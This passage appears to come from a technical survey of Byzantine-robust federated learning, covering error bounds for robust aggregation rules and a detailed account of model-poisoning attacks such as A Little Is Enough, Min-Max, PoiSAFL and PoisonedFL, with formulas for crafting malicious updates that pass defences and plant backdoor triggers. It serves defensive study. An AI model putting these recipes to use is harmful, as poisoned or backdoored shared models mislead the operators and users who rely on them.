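With one attacker in 100, the trimmed mean is guaranteed to be within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the honest updates' average, and the median within about two standard deviations. The median's bound hardly improves with fewer attackers, because the median can differ from the average even when there are none.

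These are worst cases, and some of the bounds may be loose. Bareilles and colleagues say they give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had proved a different guarantee for a slightly altered version four years earlier. For one attacker in 100, the formulas from Bareilles and colleagues place Multi-Krum's true coefficient between 0.041 and 1.33, so theory does not yet show how it compares with the trimmed mean.

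### The error that no rule can remove

The minimum in the table, $f/(n-2f)$, can be proved using only zeros and ones. Suppose six contributors send 0 and one sends 1. If the attacker sent the 1, the honest updates are all 0 and a robust rule has to return 0. But if the attacker sent one of the zeros and the 1 came from an honest contributor with unusual data, the correct answer is 1/6. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it has to return 0 in both, which is wrong in the second.

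Heterogeneity makes this problem permanent. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the honest contributors' full gradients, computed on all their data. Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent with a robust rule, the best model found satisfies

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat{\theta})\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the honest contributors' average loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest possible value, $\theta_0$ the starting model and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. The gradient would be zero at the best model. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first does not.

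Better methods cannot eliminate this error in general. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that for any training algorithm there are cases in which the squared gradient stays at least proportional to the attacker share times the honest variance, however long training lasts. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which analyses a newer training method, has a similar term in its error bound that adjusting the step size or momentum alone cannot remove. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs an example with two honest contributors and a single parameter. The aggregation rule in this example satisfies the definition above, but it makes training equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a different loss function, so training runs smoothly to the wrong solution.

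An important exception is that a very large model may be able to fit every honest contributor's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, and malicious updates become easier to spot as training approaches it. The 2020 paper by Karimireddy and colleagues proves that training can then reach the optimum, provided that the honest gradients do not differ too much for the given share of attackers. This will not help when two users give the same sentence different labels, because no single model can fit both labels. Letting contributors keep part of the model to themselves might help. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), contributors share one part of the network but train their own final layers. The paper proves an upper bound on the differences between honest gradients in the shared part, and this bound falls as that part improves.

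### Failures without an attacker

The median and similar aggregation rules can fail even when every contributor is honest. In an example from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021), an odd number of contributors each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan always return +1 or −1. Adding more contributors brings the plain average closer to 0 but does not make these rules more accurate.

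This can also happen when the values do not fall into two groups. In another of their examples, most values are close to 1 but a few are much larger, so the mean is 1.5 and the median only about 1.26. A rule that returns the median will be wrong by the same amount in every round. Gradients often have such long tails, especially in language tasks.

They also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They made each digit half as common as the one before, so the two most common digits accounted for 75 per cent of the data. Sixteen machines received random shares of the same data and computed each gradient from a single image. Gradients from images of the same digit resemble one another, so the updates for common digits formed the dense group that these rules favour. Accuracy with Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median stopped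 at 75 per cent, because the model learned the two common digits and ignored the other eight. Accuracy with the trimmed mean was not limited to 75 per cent.

Larger batches solve the problem when everyone draws from the same data, because each gradient then reflects a mixture of digits, but not when contributors hold different digits. In the 2020 paper's experiment with 20 honest contributors and unevenly distributed data, the plain average reached 98.8 per cent accuracy and the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4 per cent. An operator who adopts a median to guard against a rare attack may therefore lose the input of contributors with unusual data straight away.

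### Mixing updates before combining them

One remedy, bucketing, makes the inputs to the robust rule more alike. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, but one malicious update contaminates its group's average, so the share of malicious inputs can rise by up to a factor of $s$. With the seven updates above and $s=2$, one of the four groups is malicious, so the attacker's share rises from one seventh to one quarter.

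Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two, both without attackers and with 5 of 25 contributors attacking by copying an honest one. The table shows digit-recognition accuracy when contributors had different data.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Copying | Copying, bucketing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
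| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Bucketing improved all three robust rules, but none of them did better than the plain average. The comparison favours averaging, which would fail if the attackers sent large updates.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, is deterministic. The server replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. When the attacker sends −13, each of the six honest updates becomes 1.0 and the attacker's becomes −1.53, so the median equals the honest mean. When the attacker copies 0.2, six of the seven mixed values are 0.67, so the median is 0.67, compared with 0.9 without mixing.

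The method's guarantee concerns the worst case. If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

With one attacker in 100, this reduces the median's bound from 4.08 to 0.41. With ten attackers, the new bound is 5.39, which is no better than the old bound of 5.06. The theoretical guarantee therefore improves only when there are few attackers.

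Mixing also helped in experiments with larger shares of attackers. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 contributors, four of them malicious, whose data differed greatly. They tried five attacks on each rule and reported the lowest accuracy. Mixing raised it from 10 to 70 per cent for Krum, from 19 to 75 for the coordinate-wise median and from 27 to 79 for the trimmed mean. Bucketing did less for all three. For the geometric median, bucketing lowered accuracy from 58 to 40 per cent, while mixing raised it to 75. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98 per cent, so the best combination lost 19 points. The real loss may be larger, because these figures are the highest accuracy at any point during training, and a server without test data could not identify that point.

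*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defences, includes both methods and two forms of clipping, so operators can test any aggregation rule with one of them applied first. None of these methods removes the attacker's influence entirely. Clipping limits how far attackers can shift the model in a round, but it doesn't change malicious updates that are already within the limit. Raynal and Troncoso argue that distance-based rules in general have the same weakness, because a rule that lets participants learn from one another's updates must also allow malicious changes of the same order of magnitude.

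## Updates built to pass a single round's checks

An attacker who knows or can guess which updates a server accepts can search for the most harmful one that would pass. Published attacks differ in the check they are designed to pass and in how much they need to know about honest updates.

### Matching accuracy and distance

Bhagoji and colleagues took this approach after finding that an accuracy test would have exposed their boosted sandal update. In the stealthier version, the malicious contributor minimises a sum of three terms:

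$$\lambda L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{own data}} + \rho\,\|\Delta_m - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{prev}}\|$$

The first term is the loss on the attacker's chosen wrong label, and $\lambda = 10$ makes up for averaging among ten contributors. The second is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate on other pictures. The third keeps the malicious update $\Delta_m$ close to the honest contributors' average from the previous round. The attacker can work out that average without seeing anyone else's update by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the shared model.

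A server that tolerated a ten-point gap in accuracy would have accepted this update in 10 of 15 rounds, compared with none for plain boosting. Another version alternated between one boosted step towards the wrong label and ten steps to restore accuracy and reduce the distance. It passed both checks in almost every round, and the shared model still learned the wrong label.

Robust rules did not stop the attack either. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, with a boost of only two. Against the coordinate-wise median, the attacker needed no boost, and the model gave the wrong label with about 0.9 confidence in 11 of 14 rounds. All the contributors had similar data, which should have made a malicious update easier to spot, but making the model mislabel one picture requires a much smaller change than ruining its accuracy.

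### Hiding within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes can also ruin accuracy if the attacker makes them to every parameter at once. For each parameter $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and all its contributors send

$$x_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

Adding $z\sigma_j$ works equally well, because the method assumes that honest values follow a symmetric normal distribution.

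To choose $z$, suppose the attacker controls $m$ of $n$ contributors and wants its value to be the median. It needs a majority at or beyond that value, so some honest contributors have to lie further out than the malicious ones. The number required is

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - m$$

The attacker therefore picks the $z$ that leaves about $s$ of the $n-m$ honest values beyond it. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, this means

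$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-m-s}{n-m}$$

With 50 contributors, a majority is 26, which gives the following values.

| Malicious contributors | Honest contributors needed further out | $\Phi(z)$ | $z$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 14 of 38 | 24/38 = 0.632 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 2 of 26 | 24/26 = 0.923 | 1.43 |

The first preprint of *A Little Is Enough* divides by $n$ instead of $n-m$ and gets 1.75 for the second case. That is too large, because two of the 26 honest contributors must lie beyond the threshold, and on average only one of 26 normal values lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues give the formula with $n-m$.

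An extremely large value would move the coordinate-wise median about as far as a modest one, since the middle of the sorted list would fall among the same honest values. But a modest value also survives rules that discard outliers. Baruch and colleagues tested one such rule, a trimmed mean that keeps only the $n-2m$ values nearest the median, which would always exclude an extreme value.

Their experiments used larger deviations than the corrected formula allows. With 12 malicious contributors out of 51, the formula gives $z = 0.36$, but the experiments on MNIST digits used 1.5. Those on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used 1.0 with 20 per cent of contributors malicious. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack was 59.6 per cent. Krum lost 66 per cent of that accuracy, Bulyan 52 per cent, the trimmed mean 45 per cent and the plain average 28 per cent. Averaging did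 best because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when just 5 per cent of contributors were malicious.

An attacker can use the same margin to hide a backdoor. The attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger while penalising changes that are large relative to $z\sigma_j$, then clips any change that exceeds the limit. With 24 per cent of contributors malicious and $z = 0.2$, a bright square in the corner of a digit image made the model predict "0" in at least 99.9 per cent of tests under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by about one point. Under plain averaging, the trigger worked 37 per cent of the time.

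### Why large models and varied data leave more room

Modern models have millions of parameters, which helps the attacker more than the small value of $z$ suggests. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is $2d\sigma^2$, because both contain random variation. A malicious update at $\mu - z\sigma$ has no random variation of its own, so its expected squared distance from an honest update is

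$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{\text{mal}}-x_i\|^2 = d\sigma^2(1+z^2)$$

For any $z$ below 1, the malicious update is closer to honest updates than they are to one another. At $z = 0.34$, its distance from an honest update is about three quarters of the distance between two honest updates. Krum is designed to select central updates like this one, and identical copies from the attacker's other contributors make it appear even more central.

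The malicious update can nevertheless carry a large error. Its distance from the honest mean is $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$, all in one direction. An honest update may lie even further from the mean, but its deviation is spread over all $d$ directions and is typically only about $\sigma$ in any one direction chosen beforehand. With a million parameters and $z = 0.34$, the malicious update deviates 340 times as far in the attacker's direction as a typical honest one. Honest deviations largely cancel out when the server averages the updates, but the malicious ones don't, because they all point the same way.

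Real parameters do not vary independently, so the advantage is smaller in practice. A server could also look for the shared direction with a defence called DnC, which finds the direction in which a round's updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it.

Heterogeneity widens the range further by increasing $\sigma$. If honest contributors disagree twice as much about a parameter, the attacker can move it twice as far for the same $z$. Baruch and colleagues say this is why CIFAR-10 was easier to attack than MNIST. When they shifted every contributor's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defence, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.0 per cent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent on CIFAR-10.

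### Reversing the update and using up the distance limit

Inner-product manipulation exploits a gap in what many robust rules guarantee. A rule may promise a result within a certain distance of the honest mean $\bar{x}$, but the result can satisfy that promise and still point the wrong way. The attacker sends a small multiple of the honest mean with its sign reversed:

$$x_{\text{mal}} = -\varepsilon\,\bar{x}$$

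Late in training, the mean update is often short compared with the differences between contributors. If the mean has length 1 and honest updates typically lie 10 away from it, a malicious update with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lies only 1.5 away. If Krum selects that update, the model moves half the mean's length in the opposite direction. Reversing a plain average requires larger updates, with $\varepsilon$ above 4 if 10 of the 50 contributors are malicious.

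The Fang attack plans for a particular aggregation rule. In the version for Krum, the attacker estimates from its own contributors' honest training whether each parameter is about to rise or fall, and records the signs in a vector $s$. It then builds a model that moves every parameter the other way:

$$w_{\text{mal}} = w_t - \lambda s$$

The attack searches for a large $\lambda$ at which Krum would still select the resulting malicious model. If it finds none, it adds more malicious models close to the first, so that they count as one another's near neighbours. An attacker who does not know the server's rule has to assume one.

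Min-Max and Min-Sum do not depend on a particular rule. Both start from the honest mean and move as far as possible in a harmful direction $p$, for example opposite to the mean:

$$x_{\text{mal}} = \bar{x} + \gamma p$$

Min-Max chooses the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \|x_{\text{mal}}-x_i\| \le \max_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

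Min-Sum keeps the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all honest updates no higher than the largest such sum for an honest update. This is the same as requiring the malicious update to be no further from the honest mean than the most distant honest update is.

The six honest updates from the earlier example, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2, have a mean of 1.0, and the largest gap between any two is 2.0. An attacker trying to lower the result can therefore send an update as low as 0.2 under Min-Max. Under Min-Sum, the attacker can go as low as −0.2, because the honest 2.2 is 1.2 above the mean and the attacker may go equally far below it. Without the contributor that sent 2.2, the mean would be 0.76 and the Min-Sum limit would be 0.2. A single honest contributor with unusual data can therefore let the attacker send a more extreme update in the opposite direction.

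In a large model whose parameters vary independently, both constraints allow a shift of about one standard deviation in every parameter, no matter how few contributors the attacker controls. The median-based formula allows a shift of only 0.34 standard deviations when 12 of 50 contributors are malicious.

### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

To avoid waiting for the slowest contributors, a server in semi-asynchronous training combines, at regular intervals, whatever updates have arrived. Some contributors are therefore still working from an old version of the model, which makes their honest updates differ more. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that imitates this lateness.

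The attacker first trains a "seed" model to give wrong answers. It then trains each malicious model partly on the correct labels and partly on the seed's outputs, so that the model picks up harmful behaviour while keeping a tolerable loss. Finally, it scales the parameters to bring the model close enough to the current shared one. As its reference, the attacker uses a model $w_{\text{old}}$ that one of its own contributors trained several rounds earlier. With $F$ as the loss on the attacker's data, the two limits are

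$$F(w_{\text{mal}}) \le 2.5\,F(w_{\text{old}}), \qquad \|w_{\text{mal}}-w_t\| \le 0.8\,\|w_{\text{old}}-w_t\|$$

Pang and colleagues tested the attack with 60 contributors, 20 per cent of them malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the attack ran for the last 50 of 150 rounds. The table shows how far three attacks lowered accuracy, in percentage points, when contributors had similar data. LFR is a defence that measures how each update affects the model's performance on the server's own data, and Sageflow filters updates by their loss and the confidence of their predictions.

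| Defence | A Little Is Enough | Min-Sum | PoiSAFL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.5 | 7.1 | 58.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.4 | 11.8 | 36.2 |
| Norm clipping | 0.8 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| LFR | 0.6 | 0.4 | 47.8 |
| Sageflow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28.2 |

If the attacker knew which type of defence it faced, it could skip the steps it did not need. The attack's effect under LFR then rose from 47.8 to 79.5 points.

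Part of PoiSAFL's advantage is that its malicious contributors send an update in every round, whereas those in the older attacks worked at different speeds and missed many rounds. Honest contributors needed between one and six time units per update. If their speeds were evenly spread, about 20 of the 48 would report in an average round, alongside all 12 malicious ones. The attacker would then supply about 38 per cent of the updates with 20 per cent of the contributors. A server could reduce this effect by limiting how often each contributor may report. PoiSAFL was weaker than several older attacks against the FLARE defence on CIFAR-10, where it removed 21.6 points and simple label flipping removed 44.6.

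*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for several types of defence, each modelled as a boundary. Some defences reject every update outside the boundary, while others gradually reduce an update's weight. The attacker takes the shared model's previous update as the centre, searches near the boundary for an update whose direction still looks acceptable, and then flips the signs of some of its entries.

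Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 contributors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent taking part in each of 2,000 rounds. The attack raised the error under the geometric median to 88 per cent on MNIST, compared with 4 per cent for *A Little Is Enough*. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median and Bulyan both reached an error of 90 per cent, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes. Errors were much lower under FLAME, at 1.7 per cent on MNIST and 17.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the new attack was weaker than Min-Max, producing an error of 46 per cent compared with 90. The researchers say only that the attacker controls less than half of the contributors, so the results do not show how small a share would be enough.

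*Poisoning with a Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that concentrates the malicious change in a small part of the network. Large networks contain many parameters that contribute little, while defences often examine statistics of the whole update. The method selects a compact subnetwork, the "pill", poisons it with an existing attack and inserts it into the model during training. Guo and colleagues report that this got attacks past eight defences and increased the resulting error rates by up to seven times, and by more than two times on average. The damage depends on the starting error rate, so a sevenfold increase from 2 per cent, for example, would still leave the model 86 per cent accurate.

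### Which rules held up in a common test

Each of these papers used its own models, defences and attack strengths. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave contributors either balanced data or an uneven mix of labels drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a standard way to simulate heterogeneous data. The next table shows the average accuracy across defences when contributors sent a gradient after every training step.

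| Attack | MNIST, balanced | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, balanced | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | 52.1% | 42.8% |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 67.3% | 42.1% | 69.5% | 55.3% |
| Fang | 67.6% | 45.9% | 53.3% | 29.1% |
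| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% | 66.8% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, uneven data lowered accuracy by only about three points without an attack, but it turned three fairly weak attacks into the most damaging ones. With *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 31.6 per cent. This fits the idea that attackers can alter their updates more when honest contributors' updates differ more from one another. On CIFAR-10, the same attack had almost no effect with balanced data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small $z$ that the formula produced, whereas Baruch and colleagues had set $z$ to 1 by hand. A rule that withstands the attack at one value of $z$ may therefore fail at another.

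Crude attacks also remained effective on average because some of the defences cannot withstand large updates. A good defence has to handle both kinds of attack. The table below gives each defence's average accuracy across the attacks that write updates directly, again with one training step per round.

| Defence | MNIST, balanced | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, balanced | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
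| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Geometric median | 66.2% | 45.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Bulyan | 69.8% | 44.6% | 64.5% | 43.3% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
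| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

With balanced data, DnC, FLAME and FLTrust kept accuracy close to what it was without an attack. On MNIST with uneven data, only FLTrust did so, and Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Bulyan all did slightly worse than plain averaging. The server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the contributors' data, which gave FLTrust an advantage that many operators lack.

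When Zhang and colleagues added bucketing to Krum, accuracy on unevenly distributed MNIST data fell from 45.5 to 26.4 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that bucketing helped when attackers copied an honest contributor, so its benefit depends on the attack.

The defences rank differently against attacks that start from poisoned data, most of which plant backdoors. With balanced MNIST data, these attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time under plain averaging, but only about 12 per cent under Krum and FLAME and 11 per cent under Bulyan. Uneven data raised the rates to 39 per cent for Krum, 30 for FLAME and 22 for Bulyan. The backdoor that Baruch and colleagues fitted to the spread of honest updates, however, worked against Krum almost every time.

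These comparisons keep the share of attackers fixed, so they do not show how large a share makes each rule fail. Pang and colleagues varied the share up to 40 per cent. Even at that level, *A Little Is Enough* had little effect on three defences that use trusted server data, while PoiSAFL ruined the model under every defence they tested in that experiment.

### What the attacker has to know

Min-Max and Min-Sum in their full form require the current honest updates, because the attacker has to measure the distances between them. Inner-product manipulation requires their mean. A real attacker may not have this information in time.

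An attacker can estimate the mean and spread of honest updates by first having the contributors it controls train honestly, then measuring their updates. Baruch and colleagues designed their attack to work this way. With 12 such contributors and normally distributed values, the estimate of the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ would typically be off by about a fifth. The estimated mean would typically be off by about $0.29\sigma_j$, nearly as much as the permitted shift of $0.34\sigma_j$. These errors are random and partly cancel across many parameters, so the attack can still work. A greater problem for the attacker is that its contributors may hold unusual data, which can make their average systematically wrong. An attacker with only one contributor cannot measure the spread between contributors at all.

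In the Fang attack, the attacker can estimate the direction from their own contributors, but the attack works best if they also know the aggregation rule. Zhao and colleagues use the previous shared update as the centre, much as Bhagoji and colleagues used the previous honest average. PoiSAFL requires neither the current honest updates nor the server's rule, but it does require contributors that can report quickly and enough data to train a convincing model. When Pang and colleagues restricted the older attacks to the malicious contributors' own information, most had little effect. However, those contributors also took part less often, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the missing information.

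## How small biases add up over many rounds

The attacks in the previous section shift the model only slightly in each round. Whether these shifts add up to serious damage depends on how strongly honest contributors' updates counteract them. A model with one parameter is enough to show this.

### A constant bias against the honest pull

Let $x$ be the parameter and $x^*$ its best value for the honest contributors' data. Suppose their average loss rises on both sides of $x^*$ like a parabola:

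$$F(x) = F(x^*) + \frac{\mu}{2}(x-x^*)^2$$

In this section, $\mu$ stands for the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises, rather than for a mean. The honest gradient is $\mu(x-x^*)$, so honest contributors pull harder the further the model is from $x^*$. Now suppose the attacker adds a constant bias $b$ to the combined gradient in every round. With step size $\eta$, the parameter changes as follows:

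$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\big[\mu(x_t-x^*) + b\big]$$

The model comes to rest when the bracket is zero, which happens at a distance of $b/\mu$ from the best value. The excess loss at that point is

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{b}{\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{b^2}{2\mu}$$

If 12 of 50 contributors use the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against plain averaging, each sends the honest mean shifted by $0.34\sigma$. They have 24 per cent of the weight, so the bias $b$ in the average is about $0.08\sigma$. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the model settles about 0.8 from the best value, with an excess loss of about 0.03.

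This bias is hard to see in a single round because the average of the 38 honest gradients varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.16, twice the size of the bias. But random errors partly cancel over many rounds, while the bias always has the same sign. Over 100 rounds, the biases add up to about 8, while the random errors typically add up to only 1.6.

Neither longer training nor a smaller step size removes the offset. Because $\eta$ does not appear in $b/\mu$, a smaller step size only makes the model take longer to reach the same place. If everyone draws from the same data, using four times as many examples per gradient halves $\sigma$, which halves the offset and cuts the excess loss to a quarter. With the coordinate-wise median instead of averaging, the malicious value itself becomes the result, so $b$ is about $0.34\sigma$. The offset then grows to 3.4, and the excess loss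 is about 17 times as large.

### When nothing pulls the model back

If the model starts at $x^*$, its offset after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{b}{\mu}\Big[1-(1-\eta\mu)^T\Big]$$

The table uses $b = 0.0816$ and a step size of 0.1.

| Curvature $\mu$ | Offset after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Final offset |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
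| 0.001 | 0.81 | 7.8 | 52 | 82 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 82 | no limit |

The four offsets are still fairly similar after 100 rounds, but differ by a factor of 100 after 10,000. Where the curvature is zero, the offset is $\eta bT$ and grows with every round, like the upper limit on drift in the opening section.

Movement in a completely flat direction does not raise the honest contributors' loss, so they do not correct it. It can still do harm if the loss rises further out, or if the direction affects behaviour that the honest contributors' data do not cover, such as the response to a backdoor trigger. Large networks usually have many nearly flat directions, so an attacker has a good chance of finding one.

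### An error that memoryless rules cannot remove

A better aggregation rule might seem able to remove the bias. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that no memoryless rule can do this on every problem. Let $\delta$ be the attacker share and $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients. For any such rule, there is a problem with curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction on which the expected error after $t$ rounds satisfies

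$$\mathbb{E}[F(x_t)] - F(x^*) \ge c\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

The theorem applies to any method that would give the same result if someone shuffled the contributors' names in every round, even if the method carries information from one round to the next. For example, it covers a server that averages its combined updates over time, because the server keeps no record of who sent each update.

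Two imaginary training runs show where the bound comes from. In the noisy run, everyone is honest. Each contributor usually sends the gradient $\mu x$, but with probability $\delta/2$ it happens to draw an unusual example and sends $\mu x - \sigma\sqrt{2/\delta}$. These rare values are real data, and they place the best parameter at

$$x^* = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\delta/2}}{\mu}$$

In the attacked run, honest contributors always send $\mu x$, so the best parameter is 0. The attacker imitates the noisy run by having some of its contributors send the unusual value, randomly varying how many do so each round. The server receives the same collection of numbers in both runs, so it must give the same answer. In one of the runs, that answer must be wrong by at least half the distance between the two best values, so the excess loss is at least $\delta\sigma^2/(16\mu)$. With $\delta = 0.24$, $\sigma =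 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, this is 0.15.

A server that kept records could distinguish the two runs. In the noisy run, every contributor sends an unusual value now and then, while in the attacked run the unusual values always come from the same group. Keeping records only works if the attacker cannot change identities. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different contributors can be malicious in each round, the bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, but open systems often don't.

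The proof also assumes that the attacker sees the honest gradients and that there are enough contributors, with $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$. This requires about 32 malicious contributors for 1,000 rounds and about 41 for 10,000. All honest contributors draw from the same data, so this error is separate from the one that heterogeneity causes. Like that error, it can disappear when a very large model fits every example. The theorem shows only that a difficult problem exists, and a memoryless rule may do much better on others. But the weakness does appear in practice. On CIFAR-10, every robust rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested lost a lot of accuracy under *A Little Is Enough*, including their own clipping rule when used without memory.

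### Why many attacks partly cancel themselves

An attacker's small biases add up only if its updates keep pushing the model in the same direction. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that the updates in two earlier attacks often change direction. They measured the flipping rate, the share of parameters that a malicious update pushes in the opposite direction from the round before. If the directions were random, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

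The test used MNIST and the trimmed mean. MPAF, an attack in which fake contributors pull the model towards a random one, had a flipping rate above 35 per cent throughout. The Fang attack's rate started at around 10 per cent, and the attack caused many errors for nearly the first 1,000 rounds. Its rate then rose quickly and stayed above 40 per cent for about the last 1,500 rounds, while the model recovered its accuracy. One likely reason is that this attack opposes whatever direction the honest contributors are moving in, which is mostly noise late in training.

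Suppose that an attacker moves a parameter by one unit in each round and reverses direction with probability $q$, independently each time. Its typical displacement after $T$ rounds is then about

$$\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With $q = 0.4$ and 1,500 rounds, this is about 47 units. An attacker that never changed direction would move the parameter by 1,500.

### A fixed random direction

Xie and colleagues designed an attack, PoisonedFL, around this observation. Before training, the attacker picks a random sign for each parameter, $+1$ or $-1$, and never changes it. The attacker can choose these signs without knowing anything about the data, because moving a network far enough in a random direction makes its predictions almost random.

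If $s$ is the list of signs, every malicious contributor in round $t$ sends

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \lambda_t\,(v_t \odot s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The list $v_t$ has length one and sets the relative size of each change, while $\lambda_t$ sets the overall length. The attacker works out both from successive versions of the shared model.

To choose $v_t$, the attacker takes the last change in the shared model and subtracts its own previous update, rescaled to the same length. The sizes of the remaining entries give a rough estimate of how much honest contributors change each parameter. For the overall length, the attacker multiplies the length of the last change by a factor $c_t$:

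$$\lambda_t = c_t\,\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|$$

The factor $c_t$ starts at 8. The attacker then looks back over 50 rounds and counts how many parameters moved in the chosen direction. If the server had filtered out the malicious updates, about half would have moved that way by chance. When the count is too close to half, the attacker multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5. Otherwise, the attacker leaves $c_t$ unchanged.

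With a million parameters, a match of 50.12 per cent is enough to pass the test at the 1 per cent significance level that Xie and colleagues used. The attacker can therefore detect a very small influence on the model without knowing which defence it faces.

### What PoisonedFL did in tests

The standard experiment had 1,200 genuine contributors and 240 fakes, so the attacker controlled one sixth of the total. In each round, the server picked 10 per cent of all contributors, or 144, of whom about 24 were fakes. *Fake or Compromised?* assumed a price of about a dollar per fake, so this attack would cost around 240 dollars.

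Xie and colleagues tested plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. PoisonedFL raised the error rate by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 cases the model did only about as well as random guessing. The table shows error rates for two of the datasets. Random guessing gives an error rate of 99 per cent on Purchase, which sorts shoppers' buying records into 100 classes, and 90 per cent on MNIST, which contains images of the ten digits. FLCert trains separate models on groups of contributors and takes a vote, and FLDetector looks for contributors whose updates are inconsistent over time.

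| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Min-Max | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, Min-Max | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.2% | 75.3% | 11.1% | 14.6% | 73.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.7% | 8.5% | 86.5% | 16.7% | 38.8% | 70.5% |
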